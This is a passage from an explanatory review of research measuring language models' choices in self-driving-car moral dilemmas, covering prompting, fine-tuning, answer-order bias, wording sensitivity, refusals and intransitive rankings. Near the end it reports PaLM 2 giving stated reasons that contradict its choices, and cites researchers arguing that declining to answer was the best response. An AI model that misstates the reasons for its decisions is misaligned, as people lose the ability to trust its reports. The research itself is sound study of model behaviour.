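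Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's political shift could be sycophancy, in which the model adopts the politics that the prompt implies. They also relate it to partisan sorting, the tendency of people's political and social identities to align. A simpler reading is that the model's answers reflect a stereotype. The prompt simply describes a "conservative person", while many people who answered the 2018 survey put themselves in the middle of the political scale. If the human groups include these moderates, the gap between those groups will look smaller than the gap between committed partisans. That would still leave the result on status unexplained, because the progressive persona reverses a preference that human progressives share with everyone else.

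The standard test gives one set of AMCEs per model, so it doesn't measure how easily a user or a carmaker could change them. In these experiments, adding one sentence about politics to the prompt reversed GPT-4o's preference on status.

### Training a model on economic games

Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on new examples, whereas a prompt leaves the model unchanged. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to be either self-interested or moral and then gave it dilemmas about self-driving cars. They had first tried describing the two characters in the prompt, but GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates in economic games, and the payoffs had little effect on its choices.

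The training examples contain no cars. They come from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this choice before responding. Lu and colleagues wrote 400 examples for each character, each with different payoffs and a worked solution that ends in the best strategy. The self-interested character maximises V(x, y), its own expected payoff when it plays strategy x and expects the other player to play y. The moral character maximises

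U = (1 − κ) × V(x, y) + κ × V(x, x)

The second term is the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. It represents Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is 0.5, so self-interest and the moral term count equally.

In one example, two cooperators get 81 points each and two defectors get 38 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. When the other player has opened by cooperating, the self-interested character defects, because 90 is more than 81, while the moral character cooperates. The examples assume that the other player opens by cooperating 33% of the time, so cooperating in reply lowers the moral character's average payoff by about 3 points. But if both players opened by cooperating and also cooperated in reply, each player's payoffs as first and second mover would add up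 to 162, compared with 124 if both defected in reply.

The training worked fairly well in the games. When the opening move was cooperation, the self-interested model never cooperated in return, while the moral model did so in 89% of cases and the original GPT-4o in 98%. Lu and colleagues' estimate of κ from the models' play rose from 0.05 to 0.41 for the moral model, close to the intended 0.5. But it also rose to 0.17 for the self-interested model, for which the intended value was 0.

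The car dilemmas came from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. They don't vary the nine attributes, so they yield no AMCEs. In the first set, a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. All three models called swerving to save the pedestrians the moral choice every time, and 74% to 79% of people gave the same answer. Fine-tuning could hardly show an effect on this set, because the original GPT-4o already favored swerving.

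In the second set, the respondent imagines riding with either a family member or a coworker in a car with 20 pedestrians in its path, then rates from 0 to 100 how likely they are to buy each kind of car. Lu and colleagues ran each model 200 times and estimated the human figures in the first two rows from a chart.

| Likelihood of buying | GPT-4o | Self-interested model | Moral model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
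| Car that saves the most lives, with family | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Car that saves the most lives, with coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Car that protects its passengers, with family | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Car that protects its passengers, with coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

People approve of cars that save the most lives but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. None of the models shows this conflict. The clearest change from fine-tuning is in the self-interested model, whose willingness score drops from 88 to 20 when a family member replaces the coworker. Its answers with a family member aboard have a standard deviation of 40.1, which is what 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0 would give, so the model was fully willing in a fifth of the runs and not at all willing in the rest.

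Lu and colleagues see the drop as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes, but their formula doesn't predict it. The self-interested character values only its own payoff and sits in the car in both versions, so its companion's identity shouldn't matter. It should also favor the car that protects its passengers, but it almost never does. The moral model's steadiness is also weak evidence, because its scores of 66 and 67 for the car that saves the most lives are close to the original GPT-4o's 66 and 71.

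The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples about money can change a model's answers about self-driving cars. The standard test can't show this because it compares finished models. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the trained preferences themselves carried over. A third model, fine-tuned on 400 examples with no moral or selfish content, would help to separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

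### Weighing risks to passengers and pedestrians

In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) replaced the certain deaths of the original dilemmas with a risk of death for each group. Every scenario sets the car's passengers against pedestrians. Each group has two, four or six members, and the share of women and the share of people aged 5 to 29 are each 0%, 50% or 100%. The risk of death is 20%, 40% or 60% for passengers and 40%, 60% or 80% for pedestrians, who cross either legally or illegally. The combinations give 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios.

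GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large saved the pedestrians in every scenario, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did so in nearly all. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to minimise overall harm. However, expected deaths (each group's size multiplied by its risk) are higher for the passengers in 23% of the scenarios and equal in another 14%, so a model that minimised deaths would save the passengers in at least 23% of scenarios.

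Such one-sided answers could also result from the study's design. Saving the pedestrians always means swerving and is always "Case 1", so a model that simply chose the first option would give the same results. The researchers also refined the prompt over five rounds of 100 scenarios until the responses were stable, which could have favoured a wording that produces the same answer every time. With Takemoto's prompt, which varies the order of the cases and which group is saved by swerving, GPT-4o's AMCE for pedestrians was only a little over 0.5, meaning it saved them in roughly three in four decisions.

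Only GPT-4 varied its answers enough for a statistical model. Xu and colleagues fitted a binary logit, which adds up the influence of all the factors in a score U and converts it into a probability:

P(save passengers) = eᵁ / (1 + eᵁ)

Each factor contributes its value times a coefficient. A positive coefficient favours the passengers and a negative one favours the pedestrians.

| Factor | Coefficient for passengers | Coefficient for pedestrians |
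|---|---|---|
| Number in the group | 0.530 | −0.082 (not significant) |
| Share aged 5 to 29 | 2.192 | −0.596 |
| Share of women | 1.161 | −0.769 |
| Risk of death | 10.178 | −4.984 |
| Expected deaths (number × risk) | 0.239 (not significant) | −0.777 |

Like people, GPT-4 is more likely to save a group if more of its members would die, if more are young and if more are women. But age matters less relative to gender for GPT-4 than for people. People's AMCE for age is at least four times their AMCE for gender, while GPT-4's coefficient for age is only about twice its coefficient for gender for passengers, and slightly smaller than its coefficient for gender for pedestrians. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 amplifies the human preference for women.

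GPT-4 is less likely to save the passengers when more pedestrians are at risk of dying. Xu and colleagues misread their table when they conclude that the number of pedestrians doesn't affect its choice. Because the logit also includes expected deaths, the coefficient of −0.082 describes the effect of an extra pedestrian who has no risk of dying. At a risk of 60%, an extra pedestrian changes the log-odds of saving the passengers by −0.082 − 0.777 × 0.6 ≈ −0.55, which cuts the odds by about 42%.

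A large coefficient can also have little effect on the chance of being saved. Replacing passengers all outside the 5-to-29 age range with passengers all within it multiplies the odds of saving them by e^2.192 ≈ 9. But the constant in the score is −10.117, so GPT-4 rarely saves passengers. With four people in each group and middle values for everything else, the change raises the passengers' chance of being saved from about 0.2% to 1.8%, even when the pedestrians behave in the way that favours the passengers more.

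The coefficient for pedestrian behaviour is 2.662, but its meaning is unclear. In one passage, Xu and colleagues treat high values as indicating law-abiding behaviour, which would mean that GPT-4 is more willing to kill pedestrians who cross legally. Elsewhere they write that the models blame jaywalkers. The second reading is more plausible, since GPT-4 strongly favours lawful pedestrians in the nine-attribute test.

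A logit of this kind mostly adds up separate influences, so the researchers also fitted decision trees, which can find rules that combine several conditions. The method tries every yes-or-no split of the scenarios, keeps the one that best separates the two answers, and repeats this within each resulting group. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 1 − (p₁² + p₂²), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two answers. The impurity is 0 when all answers are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

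For GPT-4, the expected number of pedestrian deaths was the most important factor (0.30 of the total), ahead of pedestrian behaviour (0.24) and expected passenger deaths (0.24). The share of young passengers accounted for 0.15 and the share of women in either group for about 0.02. One rule in GPT-4's decision tree saves the passengers if more than two of them and at most one pedestrian are expected to die, more than a quarter of the passengers are young, and the behaviour variable is high. The trees for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo contain no clear conditions for saving the passengers. Their importance scores still add up to one but describe only a few exceptions.

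Unlike the original dilemmas, which contain no uncertainty, this experiment can show whether a model combines a group's size with its risk of death, as GPT-4 seems to do. However, it can't distinguish a preference for pedestrians from a preference for swerving, which the original dilemmas can.

### Dilemmas shown as pictures

People answered the Moral Machine from drawings, and a self-driving car would have to act on camera images. Vision-language models accept both pictures and text, so they can be used to test whether the format matters. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six such models the same dilemmas in three forms. The text form is a short description. The image form is a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description printed in the picture. In the caption form, the model first describes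 the picture and copies out its text, then decides from what it has written.

The dilemmas include the classic trolley problem, but Yang and colleagues don't use the Moral Machine's drawings or its nine attributes, so their results can't be used to calculate a distance from humans. Their design is still strong for comparing formats, because all three formats contain the same information.

When the dilemmas were given as text, most of the models became more willing to act as the number of lives saved rose relative to the number sacrificed, but this effect often disappeared when the dilemmas were given as images. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 in text as the ratio went from 1:10 to 10:1, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 in images. LLaVA 34B almost never acted in text and almost always did in images, whatever the ratio. The models also strongly favoured humans over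 animals and the young over the old in text, but nearly all preferences between kinds of people and animals fell towards zero in images.

Poor image perception doesn't fully explain the change. All six models could copy the printed text almost perfectly, and they kept much of their preferences when working from their own captions. Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but the experiment doesn't measure that. Captioning also makes the model write out the facts before it decides, so the benefit could come from the writing.

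The researchers also report that demographic features dominate decisions more when the dilemmas are shown as images instead of captions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the share of its decisions attributable to the characters' features rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images. However, this share can rise without any preference getting stronger if a model stops taking the number of characters into account.

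Moral Machine visitors who read the written descriptions also showed larger effects. A direct comparison would involve giving vision-language models the website's drawings and calculating the nine AMCEs from their answers.

Crashes with no good outcome are rare, so a model's biases could matter more in ordinary driving. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a car should stop for a pedestrian who wants to cross. They turned photographs from real driving into 3,157 text scenes and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen3 8B stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender wasn't mentioned, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. GPT-4o stopped almost every time, and its rates differed by around half a percentage point between groups.

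Yoldas and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the photographs themselves, but those results are harder to interpret because the pedestrians appear in different scenes and the researchers group them by the model's own guess at their gender, age or religion. A difference in stopping could therefore come from the street or the distance to the car. The text scenes avoid this problem. They also show that Qwen3 treats pedestrians differently even when stopping for one would kill nobody else, a bias that a forced choice between two groups can't reveal.

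## How wording, answer order and refusals affect the results

A model's choices can change with the names of the options, the order they appear in and small changes to the instruction, even when the crash is the same. Some models decline to answer many of the dilemmas, and researchers usually leave those dilemmas out of their analysis.

Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg studied these effects in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which re-tests Takemoto's four-model study. They repeated his experiment on Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results. They then corrected an imbalance in his dilemmas and gave the new version to Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, but not to PaLM 2. Finally, they varied the wording, but only for open models.

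### How a habit of choosing one label changes an AMCE

Suppose a model answers "Case 1" in a share h of the dilemmas, whatever they contain, and decides the rest by their content. Its AMCE for any attribute is then

measured AMCE = (1 − h) × a + h × b

where a is the AMCE of its content-based choices and b is the AMCE of a respondent who always answers "Case 1".

If the order of the options is random, Case 1 spares the humans as often as the pets, so b is zero. Suppose a model picks Case 1 out of habit in half the dilemmas (h = 0.5) and decides the rest by content, sparing humans in 90% of them (a = 0.8). It then spares humans in 70% of all the dilemmas, which gives an AMCE of 0.4. The habit makes the preference look weaker but can't reverse it.

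If Case 1 always means staying on course, b is 1 for that attribute. The same model then gets an AMCE of 0.5, even though it has no preference about swerving (a = 0). It seems to favour staying on course in 75% of decisions, compared with 53% for people, but only because of the Case 1 label.

The Moral Machine website randomises which outcome appears on the left to guard against answer-order effects, according to the notes in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*.

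### The order of the options in Takemoto's dilemmas

Oh and Demberg generated 50,000 dilemmas with Takemoto's code and counted which groups appeared under which label. For each of the six character attributes, one group appeared under Case 1 about three times as often as the other. For the two traffic attributes, the order was fixed. Case 1 stood for the same manoeuvre in all 24,805 dilemmas counted for swerving, and the passengers were on the same side in all 24,831 counted for passengers and pedestrians.

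In the example that Takemoto prints, Case 1 is the car that drives straight on and spares its passengers. Together with the counts, this gives the AMCEs of a respondent who answers "Case 1" every time:

| Attribute | Side that Case 1 usually spares | Share of dilemmas | AMCE from always answering "Case 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | pets | 75% | −0.5 |
| Number | larger group | 75% | 0.5 |
| Age | old | 76% | −0.5 |
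| Law | neither | 50% | 0 |
| Social status | higher | 75% | 0.5 |
| Fitness | fit | 74% | 0.5 |
| Gender | men | 75% | −0.5 |
| Passenger or pedestrian | passengers | 100% | −1 |
| Staying on course or swerving | staying on course | 100% | 1 |

Always answering "Case 2" reverses every sign. Either habit gives a distance from humans of 2.1 to 2.2, about twice that of a coin-flipper.

The directions in this table are less certain than the sizes, because Oh and Demberg don't state clearly whether they counted the groups spared or the groups killed under each label. One of their tests suggests that they counted the spared groups for the characters. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's valid answers were "(B)", so its AMCEs mostly reflected which groups the second option spares. Almost all its preferences reversed. Before the renaming, it had favoured larger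 groups, the old, the fit, men and people of higher status, which are the groups listed under Case 1. For passengers, the directions in the table are based on the printed example.

### Findings that the order could explain

GPT-4 tends to answer "Case 2". With the corrected dilemmas, in which neither label should have an advantage, it answered "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33% of the time, and gave no valid answer to the rest. If it had this habit equally in all kinds of dilemma, h would be about 0.29, and its AMCE for number in the original dilemmas could not exceed 0.71 − 0.15 = 0.56, but the measured value is over 0.9. GPT-4 must therefore choose "Case 2" out of habit mainly when it has no strong preference, so its weakest preferences are the most easily distorted.

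On fitness, GPT-4's slight preference for large people (−0.1) is small enough that answer order could have produced all of it. Oh and Demberg report that with the corrected dilemmas it is hard to tell whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B favours either side. The reversal on fitness that Takemoto found in three of his four models is therefore doubtful for at least GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The cause of GPT-3.5's apparent reversal is less clear, because it chose the two labels almost equally often.

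Other differences between models and people also suggest a habit of choosing "Case 2", which would favour humans, women, large people, people of lower status and smaller groups. PaLM 2 favours all five. The habit would explain why PaLM 2 and the two small Gemma 2 models spare smaller groups while clearly favouring humans over pets. Claude 3 Opus favours women, large people and people of lower status, but its AMCE of 0.7 for women is higher than always choosing "Case 2" could produce, so the habit can explain at most part of that preference.

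The 52-model study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto reuses the first four models' results, so any distortion in those results also affects the study. The same problem applies to its 48 newer models, including Claude and Gemma, only if they received dilemmas with the same imbalance. If they did, GPT-4o's preference for pedestrians has the same weakness as the results of Xu and colleagues, where saving the pedestrians was always Case 1.

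Takemoto has published his dilemmas and the models' answers, so a partial correction needs no new experiments. One could calculate the AMCE for fitness separately for dilemmas in which Case 1 spares the fit group and those in which Case 2 does, then average the two values with equal weight. A habit of choosing one label raises one value and lowers the other, so averaging cancels it out. This won't work for swerving or for passengers versus pedestrians, because one of the two orders never occurs in the dilemmas.

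Even the corrected dilemmas may not be perfectly balanced. One version of OLMo, an open research model, answered "Case 2" in 99% of them. That should put all its AMCEs near zero, yet it shows a marked preference for passengers. Oh and Demberg point out that 237 of its "Case 1" answers spared passengers. But so few answers can raise the AMCE by only a few hundredths, which suggests that an option's label is probably still linked to whether it spares the passengers.

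### Changing the labels and the phrasing

Oh and Demberg then gave four open models the corrected dilemmas in 16 versions, made up of eight formats, each with "Case 1/Case 2" and with "(A)/(B)". Besides the original format, they used these:

- They swapped the two labels but left the descriptions in place, so that "Case 2" came first.
- They swapped the two descriptions but left the labels in place.
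- They separated the instruction from the dilemma with double bars, or with triple hash signs.
- They turned "Respond with one word only" into a question.
- They asked which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving".
- They added the line "Never ever start your response with 'I'", to prevent refusals that begin with "I cannot choose".

| Model | Choices that changed, Case labels | Choices that changed, letter labels | Same choice in all 16 versions |
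|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

The first two columns compare each format with the original prompt and average the results. A model that guessed at random would change its choice in 50% of dilemmas. Llama 2 sometimes changed its choice far more often. With letters and the added line about "I", it changed 97% of its choices, because it had mostly answered "Case 1" to the original prompt and now always answered "(B)".

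Mistral seems to choose by position, since swapping the labels changed only 10% of its choices but swapping the descriptions changed 78%. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, changed its choices most when the labels were out of their usual order (37% with Case labels and 52% with letters). Excluding that format, an average of 13% of its choices changed with Case labels.

The last column makes the models look less stable than they are. If a model's choice had an independent 10% chance of changing in each of the 15 altered versions, it would stay the same in all of them only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some choices would have changed even with an identical prompt. Repeating the original prompt would have shown how many of the changes came from the wording.

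A model's choices can also change without changing its AMCEs. If a new wording makes a model switch from sparing women to sparing men in 100 dilemmas and from sparing men to sparing women in another 100, its AMCE for gender stays the same. In an appendix, Oh and Demberg chart the AMCEs for every version. Llama 3.1 70B's AMCEs changed most when the letters were in reverse order, and Mistral's when the descriptions were swapped.

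### Which preferences survive

To test whether a model is stable on some attributes, Oh and Demberg selected, for each character attribute, about 1,000 dilemmas in which the groups differ only in that attribute. They compared the model's choice under the original prompt with its two choices under an altered prompt, one with Case labels and one with letters, and counted the dilemma as changed unless all three choices agreed.

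| Attribute | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 88% | 36% | 56% | 16% |
| Number | 73% | 30% | 45% | 22% |
| Social status | 51% | 47% | 59% | 45% |
| Age | 90% | 56% | 54% | 59% |
| Fitness | 82% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| Gender | 80% | 66% | 67% | 70% |
| *Guessing* | *75%* | *75%* | *75%* | *75%* |

Llama 3 8B is unreliable but does better than chance on every attribute. Its sets of three answers contain a disagreement nearly 50% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing, since three guesses all agree only a quarter of the time. Oh and Demberg overlook this baseline when they conclude from the rates near 50% that the model can't reliably distinguish the sides of any attribute. Llama 3.1 70B is fairly stable on species and number, but close to guessing on gender.

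A respondent who is indifferent between saving a man and a woman has to choose arbitrarily, so a new wording may easily tip the choice. High rates on age, fitness and gender are therefore not always a failure, but they do rule out a firm preference that holds for every wording. In MultiTP, Llama 3.1 70B spared women in 85% of dilemmas. If each answer had independently had an 85% chance of sparing women, whatever the prompt, all three answers would have matched in about 62% of dilemmas (0.85³ + 0.15³), but they matched in only 30%.

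Misunderstanding the task does not explain most of the instability in the larger models. In one test, one option killed a group and the other spared the same group without harming anyone else. With Case labels, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare the group 99% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 94% of the time. This also makes it less likely that Llama 3 misreads Takemoto's wording, though it does not show what caused the model's reversed preferences in the ten-language study. Llama 2 spared the group 90% of the time with Case labels but only 51% with letters, so with letters it fails even when there is no dilemma.

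### How far the criticism reaches

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". Their evidence is strong for small open models and for the order of Takemoto's dilemmas. It is weaker for large commercial models, because they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the corrected dilemmas but not on the altered wordings, and they tested no Claude or Gemini model. On the corrected dilemmas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had consistent preferences on several attributes, although many differed substantially from those Takemoto reported.

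Question format also seems to affect models' judgements outside crash dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used everyday conflicts from Reddit and found that judgements matched across different structured question formats only 67.6% of the time.

Takemoto responds briefly to the criticism in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. He accepts that other prompts might give different numbers but expects "directional trends to remain consistent". He did not test this, since he gave all 75 configurations the same prompts. His remark also concerns how model size relates to distance from human preferences, not the direction of each preference.

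That relationship may well hold under other prompts, since Llama 3.1 70B was more stable than the smaller models. But part of it may come from small models relying on labels, which alone can put a model at a distance of more than 2. Repeating the scaling study with a random order would remove much of this effect.

MultiTP includes both orders of every dilemma, so a preference for the group listed first only pulls the results towards 50%. It also has no labels such as "Case 1". Vida and colleagues used one prompt format throughout their ten-language study, so their comparison between languages can't show how much the results depend on that format.

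### Refusals

Takemoto reports the valid response rate, the share of dilemmas in which the model clearly picks one option, for each of his models.

| Model | Valid answers | Dilemmas | Valid response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 49,989 | 50,000 | almost 100% |
| GPT-4 | 9,502 | 10,000 | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47,457 | 50,000 | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39,836 | 50,000 | 80% |

He also tried Llama 2 13B, but left it out because its rate was close to zero. Oh and Demberg got the same result, with the model mostly replying that it could not choose. They think this was the best response of all, and that models that can't reason reliably about such dilemmas should decline and warn the user.

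Whether a model refuses depends on the prompt. Llama 2 7B answered 80% of Takemoto's dilemmas but none of those in the ten-language study. MultiTP makes refusing harder by writing the start of the model's answer. If a study leaves out the models that refuse, its overall results describe only the models that answer.

Dropping individual answers can also bias an AMCE. Suppose a model forced to answer 100 gender dilemmas would spare the women in 60 and the men in 40, an AMCE of 0.2. If it instead refuses to answer 6 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, it spares the women in 54 of the 78 valid answers, or 69%, and the AMCE rises to 0.38. If it had refused at the same rate in both groups, the AMCE would have stayed at 0.2.

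The valid response rate limits how large this bias can be. If a model answers a share v of the dilemmas and its measured AMCE is a, the AMCE with every dilemma answered must lie between

v × a − (1 − v) and v × a + (1 − v)

At the two extremes, all the refused dilemmas would have gone the same way. GPT-4 answered 95% of the dilemmas, so refusals can reverse the sign of an AMCE only if its size is below about 0.05. Llama 2 7B answered 80%, which raises the limit to 0.25, so its slight preferences for men and for lawbreakers could both result from its refusals. These limits apply if refusals are equally common for all attributes, which the overall rates don't show.

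Researchers can also repeat a dilemma when a model does not give a valid answer. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), each model got up to ten attempts to answer each of 640 short dilemmas based on Moral Machine attributes. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average. Retrying keeps nearly every dilemma in the sample, so the results no longer depend on which ones a model tends to refuse. But it treats a model that answers on the ninth attempt like one that answers immediately, so researchers also need to report the number of attempts.

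### PaLM 2's stated reasons

PaLM 2 almost never refused, but the reasons it gave often didn't match its choices. In dilemmas without passengers, signals or swerving, Takemoto asked it why it had saved large people instead of fit ones. Many of the answers had nothing to do with fitness. The model often wrote "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", although both groups were the same size. It also often gave this false reason when it had saved the smaller of two unequal groups.

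Takemoto suggests that PaLM 2 may be overgeneralising from its training data, in which saving more lives is presumably a common justification. The answers would also fit a model that picks a label first and then adds a stock reason. He did not count how often each reason occurred. He asked only about choices that went against human preferences, so it is unclear whether PaLM 2 gave the same reason when it saved the larger group. Repeating the dilemmas with the two cases swapped would help show whether the choice and its reason depend on the label or on the people in the crash.

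## Whether one set of preferences lies behind a model's answers

A model's choices can contradict each other even when the wording and the order of the options stay fixed. It may choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. No single ranking fits that pattern, so it is unclear whether a model's nine AMCEs describe one set of priorities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They conclude that several internally consistent rankings often predict a model's answers better than one ranking does.

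### Choices between single characters

Chawla and colleagues used the simplest dilemmas in the original data, which set one character against another. They treated each combination of a character and a crossing signal as a separate item, so a girl crossing on green and a girl crossing on red are two items. They used 50 of the resulting 60 items, which form 1,225 pairs.

The researchers asked each model which person in every pair should be sacrificed. They used four wordings, showed the two people in both orders and labelled them with random letters, to offset any bias towards a position or a label. They sampled answers repeatedly to estimate how often a model picks one person over the other. The models have 7 to 35 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the large commercial systems.

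GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle, so no single ranking of whom to sacrifice first can fit all three.

A single cycle could arise by chance, because a model that is nearly indifferent between two characters may favor either one in a limited sample. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested all the triples of characters together.

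### What a single ranking allows

Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, distinguishes several conditions that its choice between A and C might then meet. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

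Under the strong condition, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The condition holds whenever each character has a fixed score and the same kind of random noise affects every score independently. The score gap between A and C is then the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and the larger the gap, the more often the model picks the higher-scoring character.

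Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's choices fell short of the strong condition, on average across all triples. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single ranking with noise, to see how large a shortfall chance alone would produce. On the Moral Machine characters, every model's shortfall was larger than that. This was still true when they analysed each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately, so mixing different prompts can't be the whole cause.

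A model can fail the strong condition without its choices forming cycles. Suppose a model sacrifices an old man rather than an old woman 90% of the time, the old woman rather than an athlete 65% of the time, and the old man rather than the athlete 70% of the time. The strong condition requires the last figure to be at least 90%, yet one ranking (old man, old woman, athlete) matches the majority choice in every pair. The two old people may be easier to compare because they differ only in gender. Failing the condition rules out a single ranking with equal, independent noise, but a single ranking with more complicated noise could still fit.

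### How two consistent rankings can form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each character i a score θᵢ and sets

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In this study, the model is more likely to sacrifice a character with a higher score.

Chawla and colleagues extended the formula in two ways. They allowed for a share α of answers that are coin flips, since models sometimes say they are choosing at random. They also allowed up to five sets of scores, each with a weight π, its share of the answers:

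P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

For each answer, the model in effect draws one ranking at random and follows it, with some noise. An example with invented scores and no coin flips shows how this can produce the athlete's cycle. The first ranking has a weight of 60% and gives the athlete a score of 1, the old woman 0 and the executive −1. The second has a weight of 40% and gives the athlete −4, the old woman 0 and the executive 4.

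| Who is sacrificed | First ranking (60%) | Second ranking (40%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete rather than executive | 88% | 0.03% | 53% |
| Executive rather than old woman | 27% | 98% | 55% |
| Old woman rather than athlete | 27% | 98% | 55% |

Neither ranking contains a cycle, but the combined answers do. The first ranking has more weight, so it narrowly determines the choice between the athlete and the executive. The preferences in the second ranking are much stronger, so it determines the choice in the other two pairs. If both rankings had a weight of 50%, no cycle could arise, because the majority would always choose the character with the higher total score across the two rankings.

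A mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so under a mixture the three combined percentages can't add up to more than 200%. Here they add up to a little over 160%, which a mixture could produce. If a model took each step 90% of the time, the total would be 270%, and no mixture could account for it.

Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", but the formula describes a random draw between rankings, with no vote. The difference matters for strong cycles, because a majority vote over three sets of noisy scores can produce cycles of any strength, as Makhijani and Ugander (2018) showed in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*.

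### How many rankings the models need

To count rankings of unequal weight, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number:

effective number = exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ )

It is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally. The table also shows how much each model's average shortfall from strong transitivity exceeds the shortfall expected by chance, using the median over the eight combinations of wording and order.

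| Respondent | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.9 |
| *People* | 2.57 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The two columns are only weakly related. GPT-OSS 20B has the smallest excess but the second-highest number of rankings. Gemma 4 31B fails the test for a single ranking with simple noise, yet the mixture assigns it only one ranking, so its violations must have some cause other than several rankings.

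Some of the numbers are also uncertain. Qwen 2.5 14B's fit failed the researchers' checks that the estimates had settled. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so that limit may have determined it. When Chawla and colleagues generated artificial answers from known rankings, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The better evidence for mixtures comes from prediction tests. The researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and single-ranking models to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. They repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. Across their four tasks, the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, and some of the largest gains were on the Moral Machine.

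Two of the other tasks were factual, and their results make the moral ones harder to interpret. It took 4.86 rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple rankings to confusion in factual tasks and to a plurality of values in moral ones. But the statistical pattern is the same in both, so confusion about the characters could also produce extra rankings in the Moral Machine.

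### The split in the human answers

Describing website visitors' answers to the same kind of dilemma also took more than one ranking. The ranking with the most weight, 59%, favors vulnerable people, placing children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, places high-status people, such as doctors and executives, and people who cross legally above children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% follows neither pattern.

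These are percentages of comparisons, not of people. The fit doesn't use information about which respondent made each choice, so the 26% could mean that 26% of people always protect high-status characters, or that everyone does so about a quarter of the time. Awad and colleagues found no demographic group whose average preferences opposed those of another, but averages wouldn't reveal a minority spread evenly across the groups.

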